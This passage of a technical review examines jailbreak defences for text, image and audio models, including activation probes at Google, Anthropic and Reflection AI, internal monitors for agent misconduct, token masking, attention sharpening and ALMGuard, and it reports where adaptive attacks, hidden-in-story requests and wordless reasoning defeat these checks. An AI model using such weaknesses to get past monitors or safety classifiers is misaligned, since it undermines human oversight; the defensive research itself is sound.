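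A detector could instead read the hidden state at the first decoding step, where the model predicts the first token of its output. Ri and colleagues used the state at the start of the output to predict whether reasoning models would refuse. This position is less suitable for catching jailbreaks, because when a jailbreak succeeds, the model is about to comply, and the detector would need to find signs of harm that remain even then.

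Hu and colleagues tested a detector that measures the hidden state at the final token along a fixed direction from harmless to harmful prompts. It caught 0.4% of GCG prompts on Llama and none on Qwen. They take this as a sign that GCG suppresses the signal at that token, but the detector was weak even without an attack, catching only 13% of plain harmful requests on Llama and 50% on Qwen.

On short texts, a single position can work better than pooling. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares methods across 20 domains on texts of at most 512 tokens. The average AUROC was 0.952 for the last token, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. Taking the mean over only the response raised its AUROC to 0.932, so most of the gap between the mean and the last token came from including the prompt. These texts were not jailbreaks, but the result shows that the maximum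 isn't always the better choice.

According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), a typo strongly changes the hidden state at the misspelled token, but the effect fades quickly over the tokens that follow. A detector that reads only the last token should therefore be vulnerable mainly to typos near the end of the prompt, while one that takes the maximum across tokens could raise a false alarm because of a typo anywhere.

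Alarming words can cause the same problem. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that relied on a few conspicuous words and flagged harmless discussions of game strategy. With maximum pooling, a high score at "kill" alone would be enough to flag the question about a Python process.

### Very long prompts at Google

Commercial models have to handle prompts far longer than those in the SALO tests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that read the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, in which a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

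| How the probe combines positions | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of one score | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Running average of one score, then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Separate maximum for each of several learned scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention-weighted mean over ten tokens, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The results follow the pattern in the example with 200 positions. Detectors that averaged over the whole prompt missed nearly all the attacks, while the simplest ones that used the maximum flagged too many harmless prompts. A version with 20 learned scores, each with its own maximum, missed no attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. The last method in the table avoided both problems, and the researchers chose it for further experiments.

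Training on long prompts can also correct poor pooling. With this training, the attention-weighted mean missed 1.3% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts, but training took 22 times as much compute.

The chosen probe still missed 42% of the harmful requests that another model had hidden in stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but they also say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

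### A probe backed by a second classifier at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads all of the model's layers at every token of the conversation, including the reply as the model writes it. In training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens so that one unusual token can't cause an alarm. In use, it keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number.

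The training labels state whether a whole exchange is harmful, although most of its tokens may be harmless. The researchers therefore weight the error at each token $t$ by its averaged score $\bar z_t$:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

They used $\tau = 1$. If two of 200 averaged scores were 4 and the rest were 0, those two would together receive about 36% of the weight, compared with 1% if all tokens counted equally. As $\tau$ approaches zero, only the highest score counts. The probe can therefore give low scores to the harmless part of a harmful exchange without much penalty.

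When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and refusal depends on a combination of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 recorded what the system would have done without blocking any queries. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, some of which may have been harmful.

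Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues report one serious vulnerability. No attack obtained answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The second classifier makes a high false positive rate in the first stage tolerable. SALO's 10% on XSTest would be far too high if the system refused every flagged request, but it might be acceptable if the system only checked those requests again. Hu and colleagues expect a much lower rate on ordinary traffic, where fewer requests are ambiguous, but they did not measure it.

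### Finding the harmful part of a long conversation

Coding agents produce long conversations that may contain a few harmful steps among ordinary work. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe called ICP for Reflection AI's Beam model. At every token, a small recurrent network updates a summary of the conversation so far and produces a score. ICP can therefore use earlier context without averaging all the scores. To evaluate ICP, the researchers split each conversation into chunks, such as a request or an action, and took the highest score in each.

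With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, ICP detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new data and flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, so its false positive rate varied about tenfold with the kind of traffic. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, it detected only 65.0% of harmful chunks.

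One experiment compared probes trained on a label for each chunk of a conversation with probes trained on a single label for the whole conversation. In one matched pair, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, while the conversation-trained probe scored 0.641 (0.5 is chance). The conversation-trained probe was slightly better at ranking whole conversations, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. A detector can therefore recognise that a conversation contains harm without locating it well, so its highest-scoring tokens aren't necessarily where the harm is.

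Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. If attacks that ICP flagged by the end of the response count as blocked, the share of all attempts that succeeded fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from ICP, so this was not an adaptive test. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack still went unflagged.

### Monitors for the models' own misconduct

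Developers also use hidden states to monitor their own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a human response. Alfano and colleagues, in their comparison of published probes, describe an OpenAI design that uses attention with a decay to combine positions.

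Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that newer models can do more of their thinking without putting it into words, which makes monitors that read only text less reliable. This is a reason to rely more on detectors that read hidden states. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate hidden states into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That assessment does not cover classifier probes like the one in Constitutional Classifiers++.

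Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool in which one model turns a hidden state into a text description and a second model tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The descriptions became more informative during training, but a plausible but wrong description could still cause a monitor that relies on it to raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

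## Masking, damping and pruning influential positions in text and images

Unlike detectors, which only decide whether to flag a request, some defences look for the positions with the most influence on the answer, weaken or remove them, and let the model answer what is left. This could stop an attack that depends on a few positions while leaving most of the request intact.

### Shrinking the words that favour agreement

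Successful jailbreaks often get a model to open its answer with an agreeing phrase. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, use this to find the words responsible. Their defence has three steps:

1. Calculate how likely the model is to reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this."
2. Compute the gradient norm of that reply at each token of the user's message, and select the 25% of tokens with the largest norms.
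3. Multiply the embeddings of the selected tokens by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and generate the answer from the altered message.

The researchers shrink the embeddings instead of deleting the tokens because earlier work found that deletion made answers to ordinary questions considerably worse. They set $\beta$ to 0.3 for Vicuna 7B and 0.5 for Llama 2 7B.

In tests with six attack families and 100 harmful requests, the average attack success rate on Vicuna fell from 73.0% to 14.2%. Gradient Cuff, a detector based on the value and gradient of a refusal score, was the best of the other defences that kept the model's answers useful, at 24.3%. The Llama 2 results are little help in comparing the defences, because the others also brought its rate close to zero. Shrinking randomly chosen tokens gave weaker protection, so the choice of tokens matters.

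The strength of the shrinking matters a great deal too. The researchers combined their method with Self Reminder, a system prompt that reminds the model to behave responsibly, and varied $\beta$ on Vicuna. The win rate is the share of ordinary questions on which a judge model preferred Vicuna's answer to that of an older model:

| $\beta$ | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinking | 42.7% | 68.4% |
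| 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| 0.4 | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 32.8% |

Near-complete protection reduced the win rate by about a fifth. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Token Highlighter by at most 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 2 points on Llama 2.

The ranking does not quite match what the defence does next. If $Q$ is the set of selected tokens and $A_i$ is the gradient-times-input score for the agreeing reply, shrinking changes the log-probability of that reply by approximately

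$$-(1-\beta)\sum_{i \in Q} A_i$$

A token with a large gradient norm can have an $A_i$ of zero or less, and shrinking its embedding then has almost no effect or makes agreement more likely. Ranking by $A_i$ would avoid both problems for small changes, but cutting an embedding by half or more is a large change, so only an experiment could show which ranking works better.

### What the highlighted words explain

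In Hu, Chen and Ho's examples with GCG, every token the method selected was in the adversarial suffix. In their examples of jailbreaks written by another model, the selected tokens included the role the target model was asked to play and the instruction to begin by agreeing.

For harmful requests with no jailbreak, the highlighted tokens were mostly words and punctuation that mark a question or command, such as "How", "Please" and "?", rather than the words that make the requests harmful.

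The researchers nevertheless recommend using the highlights to explain refusals to users and developers, and IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* offers the method for examining jailbreak prompts. The method has better support for examining jailbreak prompts than for explaining refusals. For example, if a model refused to explain how to kill a Python process, the highlights might well miss "kill".

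*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses the same score to find false answers that an attacker has planted in documents a model retrieves. Here too, the aim is to find text that pushes the model towards a particular output.

### Restoring attention to the harmful request

In *Attention Slipping* (2025), the same three researchers, Hu, Chen and Ho, later studied why the defence works. They divided the attention the final token gives to the harmful part of a jailbreak prompt by the attention it gives that part without the jailbreak. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across attention heads fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 as the GCG attack progressed. The ratio also fell in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and under two other kinds of attack. Arditi and colleagues had seen a similar shift with one suffix in one small model.

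The more strongly Token Highlighter shrank the selected tokens, the more attention returned to the harmful request and the less often the attack succeeded. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the prompt, had the same two effects. These results show only a correlation between attention and attack success, because both defences also damage the jailbreak text, which could stop the attack by itself.

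A more direct test changes the model's attention without changing the words of the prompt. The researchers' Attention Sharpening method divides the raw attention scores for the prompt by a temperature $T$ below 1 before turning them into weights. With $T = 0.5$, a 60–40 split of attention between two tokens would become about 69–31. The total attention to the prompt stays the same.

Attention Sharpening protected the four models about as well as Token Highlighter and much better than SmoothLLM, with no extra computation. This strengthens the case that attention matters. But sharpening gives more weight to whatever already has the most attention, which may be the jailbreak text. The researchers note that the model may then miss the request and answer something else, which also counts as a failed attack.

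### The few visual tokens that an attack needs

An attacker can also alter an image so slightly that people don't notice, yet the model answers an innocent question with output the attacker chose, such as a link to a malicious website. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an attack depends on the whole image.

The researchers moved a window along the sequence of visual tokens, replaced the vectors inside it with zeros, and recorded how often the attack still worked. On Qwen2-VL, zeroing most windows barely changed the success rate, but zeroing a few narrow ones made it collapse. They saw this pattern with an altered image that forced a fixed output, an attack confined to a patch of the image, and a jailbreak image.

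This shows that a few visual tokens were necessary for these attacks, whereas the audio experiment by Fang and colleagues showed that changes to a few audio tokens were sufficient. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that their critical tokens alone could sustain the full attack, but the window test can't show this because every run kept all the tokens outside the window.

Their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), scores each visual token, replaces the top 5% with zeros, and then lets the model answer. At Gemma 4's default of 280 visual tokens, that would be 14 tokens.

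### Why the first word of the answer can mislead

The natural score would be the gradient norm for the attacker's whole output, but it is slow to compute. Using the gradient for the first word alone is faster, but it can fail when the attacker's output begins with the same word as an ordinary answer, such as "I".

The researchers' first theorem describes this case. Let $t$ be the shared first token and $e_j$ the vector at visual token $j$. Suppose that the model is almost certain of $t$ when it sees the clean image, that the attack moves the visual vectors by at most a small $\varepsilon$, and that the log-probability of $t$ varies smoothly. Then

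$$\nabla_{e_j} \log P(t \mid \text{altered image}) = \nabla_{e_j} \log P(t \mid \text{clean image}) + O(\varepsilon)$$

where $O(\varepsilon)$ stands for a remainder that shrinks at least in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The attack barely changes the gradient, so a ranking based on it would reflect whatever makes the model begin with that word anyway.

The warning is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't show that the attack leaves no usable trace. According to the proof, the gradient on the clean image is close to zero because of saturation. The remainder is small too, but could be as large as the main term.

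To avoid depending on a particular word, GTM uses the score

$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h \rVert \big\rVert$$

where $h$ is the final token's hidden state after the last layer. The score measures how strongly a small change at visual token $j$ could lengthen or shorten $h$. A second theorem states that, for a successful attack, $s_j$ is proportional to the gradient norm for the attacker's whole output, apart from another remainder of order $\varepsilon$. The two would then rank the visual tokens in nearly the same order.

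This theorem assumes that, near the altered image, $h$ and the log-probabilities of the later words respond almost in proportion to small changes in the visual vectors (local linearity). That is plausible if the changes are small enough, but some of the attacks tested could alter the image by any amount.

Two other assumptions are harder to accept:

- The proof treats the later words of the output as depending on the image mainly through $h$. In a transformer, later positions read the states that enter each layer, never the state that leaves the last one. Once the model has chosen the first word, $h$ has no further effect.
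- The proof also assumes that the direction in which $h$ most affects the attacker's output is the direction of $h$ itself. Without this, a change in the length of $h$ need not have anything to do with the attack.

The case for GTM's score therefore rests on experiments. When the first words differed, GTM and a version using the first-word gradient both reduced attack success to 0.9%. When the first words matched, GTM reduced it to 24.6% and the first-word version to 30.9%. These rates are consistent with 27 and 34 successes in 110 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Better evidence comes from a larger test on two jailbreaks that control the start of the answer. For one jailbreak, attack success was 7.9% with GTM's score and 13.1% with the first-word gradient. For the other, it was 20.2% and 31.5%. GTM's score seems to help, but some attacks still succeed.

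### Results of masking 5% of the visual tokens

The main experiment used altered images with five different goals, such as leaking private information or making the model refuse harmless questions. The table compares GTM with two other defences. ECSO turns the image into a text description, and DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean the image:

| Average attack success | No defence | ECSO | DiffPure | GTM |
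|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 90.5% | 68.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 99.1% | 76.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.6% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

DiffPure stopped every attack, but it distorts writing in pictures. In one example, it led the model to misread the price of a bottle of wine. It also took 7.22 seconds per query, compared with 3.50 for GTM and 3.28 with no defence.

GTM masks only visual tokens and, as one would expect, worked less well when the attacker had altered the text as well as the image. It reduced the success rate of one such attack, UMK, from 98.2% to 24.6%, and that of another, BAP, from 30.9% to 20.9%.

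The paper's conclusion leaves adaptive attackers to future work, but an appendix does test some. Each column gives the limit on how far an attack could change a pixel, out of 256 levels:

| Attack success on Qwen2-VL | Limit of 32 | Limit of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, no defence | 82.7% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary attack, GTM | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Best adaptive attack, GTM | 19.1% | 31.8% |

GTM still blocked most attempts, but attack success rates were no longer near zero. The result is also relevant to the window test. If an attack can succeed after GTM has masked the top 5% of the visual tokens, then not every attack needs to depend heavily on a few tokens, even though the ordinary ones do.

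### Removing tokens for two layers and then putting them back

GTM masks visual tokens before the first layer of the language model, so their information is permanently lost. In *SafePTR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) remove tokens only in the layers where those tokens seem to do the most harm. They studied LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and DeepSeek-VL2.

To find those layers, they removed the hidden states of the image or the text, whichever carried the attack, from two to four layers at a time. Removing them in certain early-middle layers reduced attack success from 67.3% to 4.2%. SafePTR then works in four steps:

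1. Add an instruction that tells the model to answer safely and to say sorry if the content is harmful.
2. In two vulnerable layers, compare each token's hidden state with those of the instruction, using cosine similarity.
3. Remove the 10% of tokens that are least similar, choosing separately among image and text tokens.
4. After those layers, put the removed tokens back, with hidden states from a parallel run in which they were never removed.

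FigStep is a benchmark that presents harmful instructions as pictures of text. Average attack success on it fell from 51.0% to 1.6% in LLaVA-1.5, from 53.4% to 3.6% in MiniGPT-4 and from 54.4% to 0.4% in DeepSeek-VL2.

Chen and colleagues say that less than 1% of tokens are responsible for unsafe behaviour. That figure is the share of tokens whose distance from the safety instruction exceeded a threshold. It was 0.56% to 0.93% in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and 1.25% to 1.66% in DeepSeek-VL2. If those tokens alone were responsible, removing slightly more of them should be enough. The researchers' own results for LLaVA-1.5 suggest otherwise:

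| Share of tokens removed | Attack success, FigStep | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0% | 52.3% | 30.3 |
| 2.5% | 39.4% | 43.6% | 32.1 |
| 5% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 31.8 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 32.3 |
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.1 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.6 |

MM-Vet measures general skill with images. Removing 2.5% of the tokens, about four times the share labelled harmful, stopped few attacks, but removing 5% stopped most. Either the attacks depend on more tokens than the threshold picked out, or distance from a safety instruction only roughly indicates which tokens matter. The researchers saw signs of the second problem. In one picture, the most distant tokens covered armed figures and smoke but also parts of the background.

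The safety instruction could explain some of the protection, since the model reads it along with the request. The 2.5% row suggests the instruction has little effect by itself. A clearer test would keep the instruction and remove randomly chosen tokens.

### Projecting hidden states away from harmful directions

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) use a ranking of tokens to choose which ones to use for finding certain directions in the hidden states. Their method, CARE, removes those directions but keeps every token.

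For each visual token $i$ with state $v_i$ and each text token $j$ with state $t_j$, CARE computes a similarity and then adds up how much it varies across the text:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i - t_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad s_i = \sum_j \big(K_{ij} - \bar K_i\big)^2$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\bar K_i$ is the token's average similarity to the text. A visual token scores high if it resembles some words much more than others. In the request about the door, the tokens over the lock might score high because they resemble the word "lock". The score itself contains nothing about harm. That comes from comparing harmful examples, in which an attack worked, with harmless ones.

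The researchers rank the text tokens in a similar way and keep the top eighth in each example. They then find the 256 directions along which the states from harmful examples vary most relative to those from harmless ones. When the model answers a new request, CARE reduces the output of the middle layers' MLPs along these directions.

On Qwen2.5-VL, CARE reduced attack success from 20.0% to 6.6% on the benchmark JailBreakV and from 36.3% to 8.7% on MM-SafetyBench. Attack success rose to 26.7% on MM-SafetyBench without the image correction and to 14.3% on JailBreakV without the text correction, so both kinds of token contribute. To show that the ranking helps, the researchers would need to compare CARE with a version that finds its directions from all the tokens.

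The projection also made the model more cautious. It refused 21.9% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in ORBench, up from 15.1%.

### Finding what pushes towards compliance

None of the four rankings measures how much a position contributes to a refusal. Token Highlighter looks for tokens that could change how likely the model is to agree, and GTM looks for visual tokens that strongly influence the state from which the answer begins. In an attack, both mostly find tokens that push the model towards the attacker's goal. SafePTR and CARE compare tokens with an instruction or with the rest of the text, which is even less direct.

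A drop in attack success does not necessarily mean that the model refused more often, because an attack can fail without a refusal. In one of GTM's examples, a user asked for an antonym of "happy", and an altered image made the model output a command that leaked the question. After masking, the model answered "Sad", which is correct and not a refusal. In another example, the user asked for a program to break into a secure network, and masking the image made the model refuse. The defence had not changed the request's text, so the text could trigger the refusal once the image no longer interfered.

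FigStep puts the harmful instruction in the picture. Removing the most unusual visual tokens may make the instruction unreadable, so that the model gives a harmless answer. The attack's success rate would then fall just as it would if the model had detected the harm. Reporting refusals separately from irrelevant answers would help to distinguish these two explanations.

Researchers could use the same tools to study refusal directly. They would take plain harmful requests that the model refuses, mask the highest-ranked positions, and see whether the model then complies. They would also need to check that the model can still identify what is being requested, since masking a harmful word can make the request look harmless.

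### When the influential patch is the one the user asked about

Masking can also remove information the user needs. GTM zeroes 5% of the visual tokens in every image, whether or not the image is an attack. If a user asked which brand of lock was on the door, the six tokens over the lock could easily be among the 14 most influential ones. The model would then have to answer from whatever information about the lock the vision encoder had spread to neighbouring tokens.

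GTM clearly lowered Qwen2-VL's scores in results given in an appendix, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as causing almost no loss of ability. The model's MM-Vet score fell from 62.3 to 56.8, and its accuracy on HR-Bench-4K, which asks about very small objects in large pictures, fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. Both are relative declines of about 9%, so performance on small objects did not fall more than performance on other content. The researchers suggest that information about a small object is usually spread over several tokens, whereas an attack depends heavily on a few.

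That explanation is plausible for a model with a vision encoder, but it may not hold for one without, such as Gemma 4 12B. The averages also don't show whether the wrong answers came from images in which GTM had masked the relevant object. Comparing the masked tokens with the object's location would show whether they did.

SafePTR shows that much of the loss is avoidable. When Chen and colleagues removed tokens from LLaVA-1.5 without restoring them, the MM-Vet score fell from 30.3 to 24.5. When they restored the tokens after the vulnerable layers, the score rose to 32.3. Restoring the tokens also slightly lowered attack success on FigStep, from 3.8% to 1.6%, which is surprising because it brings the suspicious content back. This suggests that the layers in which a token is present can matter as much as the token itself.

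Masking could also make a model less safe. If a user asks "Can I cross now?" and the photograph shows a red light, the tokens over the light should strongly influence the answer. GTM might delete these tokens, whereas the repair by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues strengthens attention to them. The tests of GTM covered altered images and general skills, not ordinary photographs of hazards, so the size of this risk is unknown.

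A developer could limit these drawbacks by masking only the inputs that a detector flags. If the detector flagged 1% of harmless images, the other 99% would reach the model intact. But an attacker could then succeed by getting past either the detector or the masking.

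## Audio models: a defence built on a few frequency bands

The defences for text and images weaken or remove whole positions. With sound, a developer can also target frequencies, because a recording varies in both time and frequency. The spectrogram of the four-second voice message about the lock is a grid with 128 rows, one for each mel bin, and 400 columns, one for every 10 milliseconds.

If the word "neighbour's" lasts 0.4 seconds, it fills 40 columns from top to bottom, which is 10% of the grid. A steady hum in 13 mel bins fills 13 rows from end to end, also about 10%, but the two regions share only 1% of the grid. If a model were sensitive to the hum, adding up the gradients in each row would reveal that sensitivity, while adding them up in each column would spread the hum's influence over the whole recording. Column sums would work better than row sums for detecting sensitivity to the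 word.

Fang and colleagues found that about 16% of the audio tokens held 90% of the gradient energy, which shows concentration in time. The defence ALMGuard relies on mel bins, which are frequency bands, and concentration in either time or frequency is not evidence of concentration in the other.

### How ALMGuard chooses mel bins

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, add one fixed, learned signal to every recording a model receives. They hypothesise that well-aligned audio models contain "safety shortcuts", meaning sensitivities to certain inputs that steer the model towards safe behaviour. The signal is meant to activate these shortcuts without making speech harder to understand. The method has five steps:

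1. Take 50 harmful spoken requests and apply three kinds of attack to them.
2. For each mel bin, measure two average gradients, one for giving a stock refusal and one for transcribing the speech correctly with Whisper, a speech recognition model.
3. Divide the first gradient by the second and keep the 48 bins with the highest ratios.
4. Learn one signal, confined to those bins, that makes the refusal as likely as possible across the attacked recordings.
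5. Add this signal to the spectrogram of every new recording, harmful or not.

If $x_{f,t}$ is the value of the spectrogram in bin $f$ at time $t$, and $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on the refusal, the gradient for the safe reply and the ratio are

$$g_f^{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{safe}}}{\partial x_{f,t}}\right|, \qquad s_f = \frac{g_f^{\text{safe}}}{g_f^{\text{speech}} + \varepsilon}$$

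where $g_f^{\text{speech}}$ is the same average for the transcription loss and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Averaging over $t$ discards all information about when a change would matter. Three invented bins show how the ratio works:

| Mel bin | Gradient for the safe reply | Gradient for transcription | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 20 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.2 | 3 | 0.4 |
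| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If ALMGuard could keep only one bin, it would keep C, even though a small change to A would affect the safe reply four times as much. This choice makes sense for a defence, because changing A would also badly disrupt the transcription. But it means the chosen bins are not necessarily the ones that most influence refusal.

### How few bins are enough?

Jin and colleagues write that only a small subset of frequency bands matters much for stopping jailbreaks. Their standard setting adds the defensive signal to 48 of the 128 frequency bins, more than a third, so a test with 16 bins on Qwen2-Audio is better evidence for this claim. Against AdvWave-P, an attack that alters the sound, the 16-bin signal reduced attack success from 80.8% to 12.5%. A signal in all 128 bins did no better (12.7%).

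More bins did help against PAIR-Audio, an attack that rewords the request. Its success rate was 45.0% with no defence, 34.9% with 48 bins and 27.5% with all 128. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the researchers used all the bins because fewer failed against such attacks. A few bins can therefore be enough against one kind of attack, but it would take a test with 16 randomly chosen bins to show that the choice of bins matters for the protection itself.

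The highest-ranked bins were similar in all four models tested, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that the models have similar shortcuts. However, the transcription gradient comes from Whisper whichever model the signal is meant to protect, so half of the ratio would be much the same for every model even if their shortcuts had nothing in common.

### Results against six attacks

The researchers tested ALMGuard against three attacks that alter the sound and three that work through the wording or context. They compared it with five simpler defences, including random noise and In-Context Defense (ICD), which puts two examples of refused requests in the prompt. These are the average attack success rates:

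| Model | No defence | ALMGuard | Best simpler defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 52.5% | 16.1% | 21.1% (random noise) |
| LLaMA-Omni | 48.2% | 8.1% | 18.2% (ICD) |
| Lyra-Base | 29.0% | 13.5% | 9.1% (ICD) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.9% | 20.7% | 21.5% (ICD) |
| All four | 41.6% | 14.6% | 21.6% (ICD) |

ALMGuard had the lowest average on three of the four models, though only narrowly on Qwen2.5-Omni. ALMGuard's average across all six attacks is 14.6%. In their abstract, Jin and colleagues give a much lower figure, 4.6%, and describe it as the average for advanced attacks made specifically for audio models, but it matches the average for just one such attack, AdvWave.

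The difference comes mostly from attacks that reword the request. ALMGuard reduced the average success rate of PAIR-Audio from 39.1% to 26.3%, and that of PAP-Audio, which uses persuasion, from 41.2% to 36.0%. ICD lowered both rates more, to 24.7% and 32.4%.

Some of ALMGuard's protection may come from disrupting a fragile attack rather than activating a shortcut. On Qwen2-Audio, random noise cut AdvWave's success rate from 86.4% to 3.7%, and ALMGuard cut it to 3.1%. The results on LLaMA-Omni better support the shortcut explanation. Noise left AdvWave's success rate there at 54.8%, compared with 2.9% for ALMGuard. ALMGuard also reduced PAIR-Audio's success rate on that model from 40.9% to 12.8%, even though PAIR-Audio contains no altered sound to disrupt.

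### Harmless tasks and adaptive attacks

ALMGuard raised the share of words that Qwen2-Audio transcribed wrongly from 6.9% to 8.7%. Without the restriction to 48 bins, the share rose to 26.9%, so restricting the signal protects speech recognition. A judge model's rating of Qwen2-Audio's answers to general questions about recordings fell from 6.25 to 5.69 out of 10. Lyra-Base improved slightly on both measures. Qwen2.5-Omni, whose signal covered every bin, had the largest drop in answer quality, from 7.26 to 6.02.

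Jin and colleagues also tested ALMGuard on LLaMA-Omni against an adaptive version of AdvWave, in which the attacker knows the defence's signal and takes it into account. The attack succeeded 66.2% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary version against ALMGuard and 78.1% with no defence. The researchers describe ALMGuard as strongly robust because the other defences did worse, with attacks succeeding 72.9% to 80.6% of the time. But ALMGuard uses the same signal for every recording, and a 66.2% success rate means it offers little protection once an attacker has a copy of that signal.

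### What the theory guarantees

Jin and colleagues present a theorem to explain why ALMGuard should work on attacks it was not trained on. Let $\hat R(\delta)$ be the average safety loss with signal $\delta$ on $n$ training recordings, and $R(\delta)$ the expected loss on attacks in real use. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$R(\delta) \le \hat R(\delta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

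With 50 requests under three attacks, $n$ is 150, and the last term is 0.11 for $\alpha = 0.05$. The researchers conclude that a low training loss guarantees a low loss on unseen examples and unseen attacks.

That conclusion doesn't hold for new kinds of attack. The theorem assumes that the training recordings are drawn independently from the same distribution as the attacks in real use, but three attack families researchers picked are not a random sample of what attackers will try. Among attacks left out of training, average success fell from 29.3% to 1.9% for one by Gupta and colleagues that alters the sound, but PAP-Audio remained nearly as successful as before.

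Even for familiar attacks, the proof holds only for a signal fixed in advance, whereas ALMGuard fits the signal to the same recordings that $\hat R$ averages over. The signal may suit those recordings unusually well, which would make $\hat R$ too low. Measuring the loss on fresh recordings would solve this.

The proof also assumes that the loss per token never exceeds $\log V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and divides by $\log V$ to get a scale from 0 to 1. But $\log V$ is the loss for a uniform guess, and the loss can exceed this if the model gives a refusal a very low probability. A margin of 0.11 is also not small on this scale. For a vocabulary of 150,000, it corresponds to about 1.3 in log-probability, enough to make each token of the refusal nearly four times less likely.

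A second result sets an upper limit on the damage to harmless tasks. The limit is proportional to the number of bins and the maximum size of the signal, which fits the finding that using fewer bins disrupts transcription less. The limit also depends on two sensitivity constants that the researchers did not measure, so its value is unknown.

### Steering with speech and with text

Other defences change the model's hidden states instead of the recording. Arditi and colleagues had made text models refuse by adding a vector to their hidden states. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this technique to audio models in *SARSteer*, using spoken requests to compute the vectors, and it made the models less safe. On one set of harmful spoken requests, the attack success rate in Qwen2-Audio rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with a vector pointing from harmful requests to safe ones, and to 90.8% with a vector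 pointing from answered requests to refused ones.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to how speech is represented. In text, the hidden states for harmful and safe requests overlap in the early layers and separate later, but in speech they are far apart from the start. The similarity between the two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 for text and 0.06 for speech. They conclude that harmful and safe spoken requests have no shared space in which a vector could move a harmful request towards safety.

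A simpler explanation for the first vector's failure is that it points from harmful towards safe requests, the opposite of the refusal direction in the work by Arditi and colleagues. Adding it should make a harmful request look harmless to the model and so encourage compliance, which is what happened. The second vector points towards refusal, so its failure is better evidence of a problem with speech, though it did reduce attack success in Voxtral-Mini from 34.0% to 26.8%.

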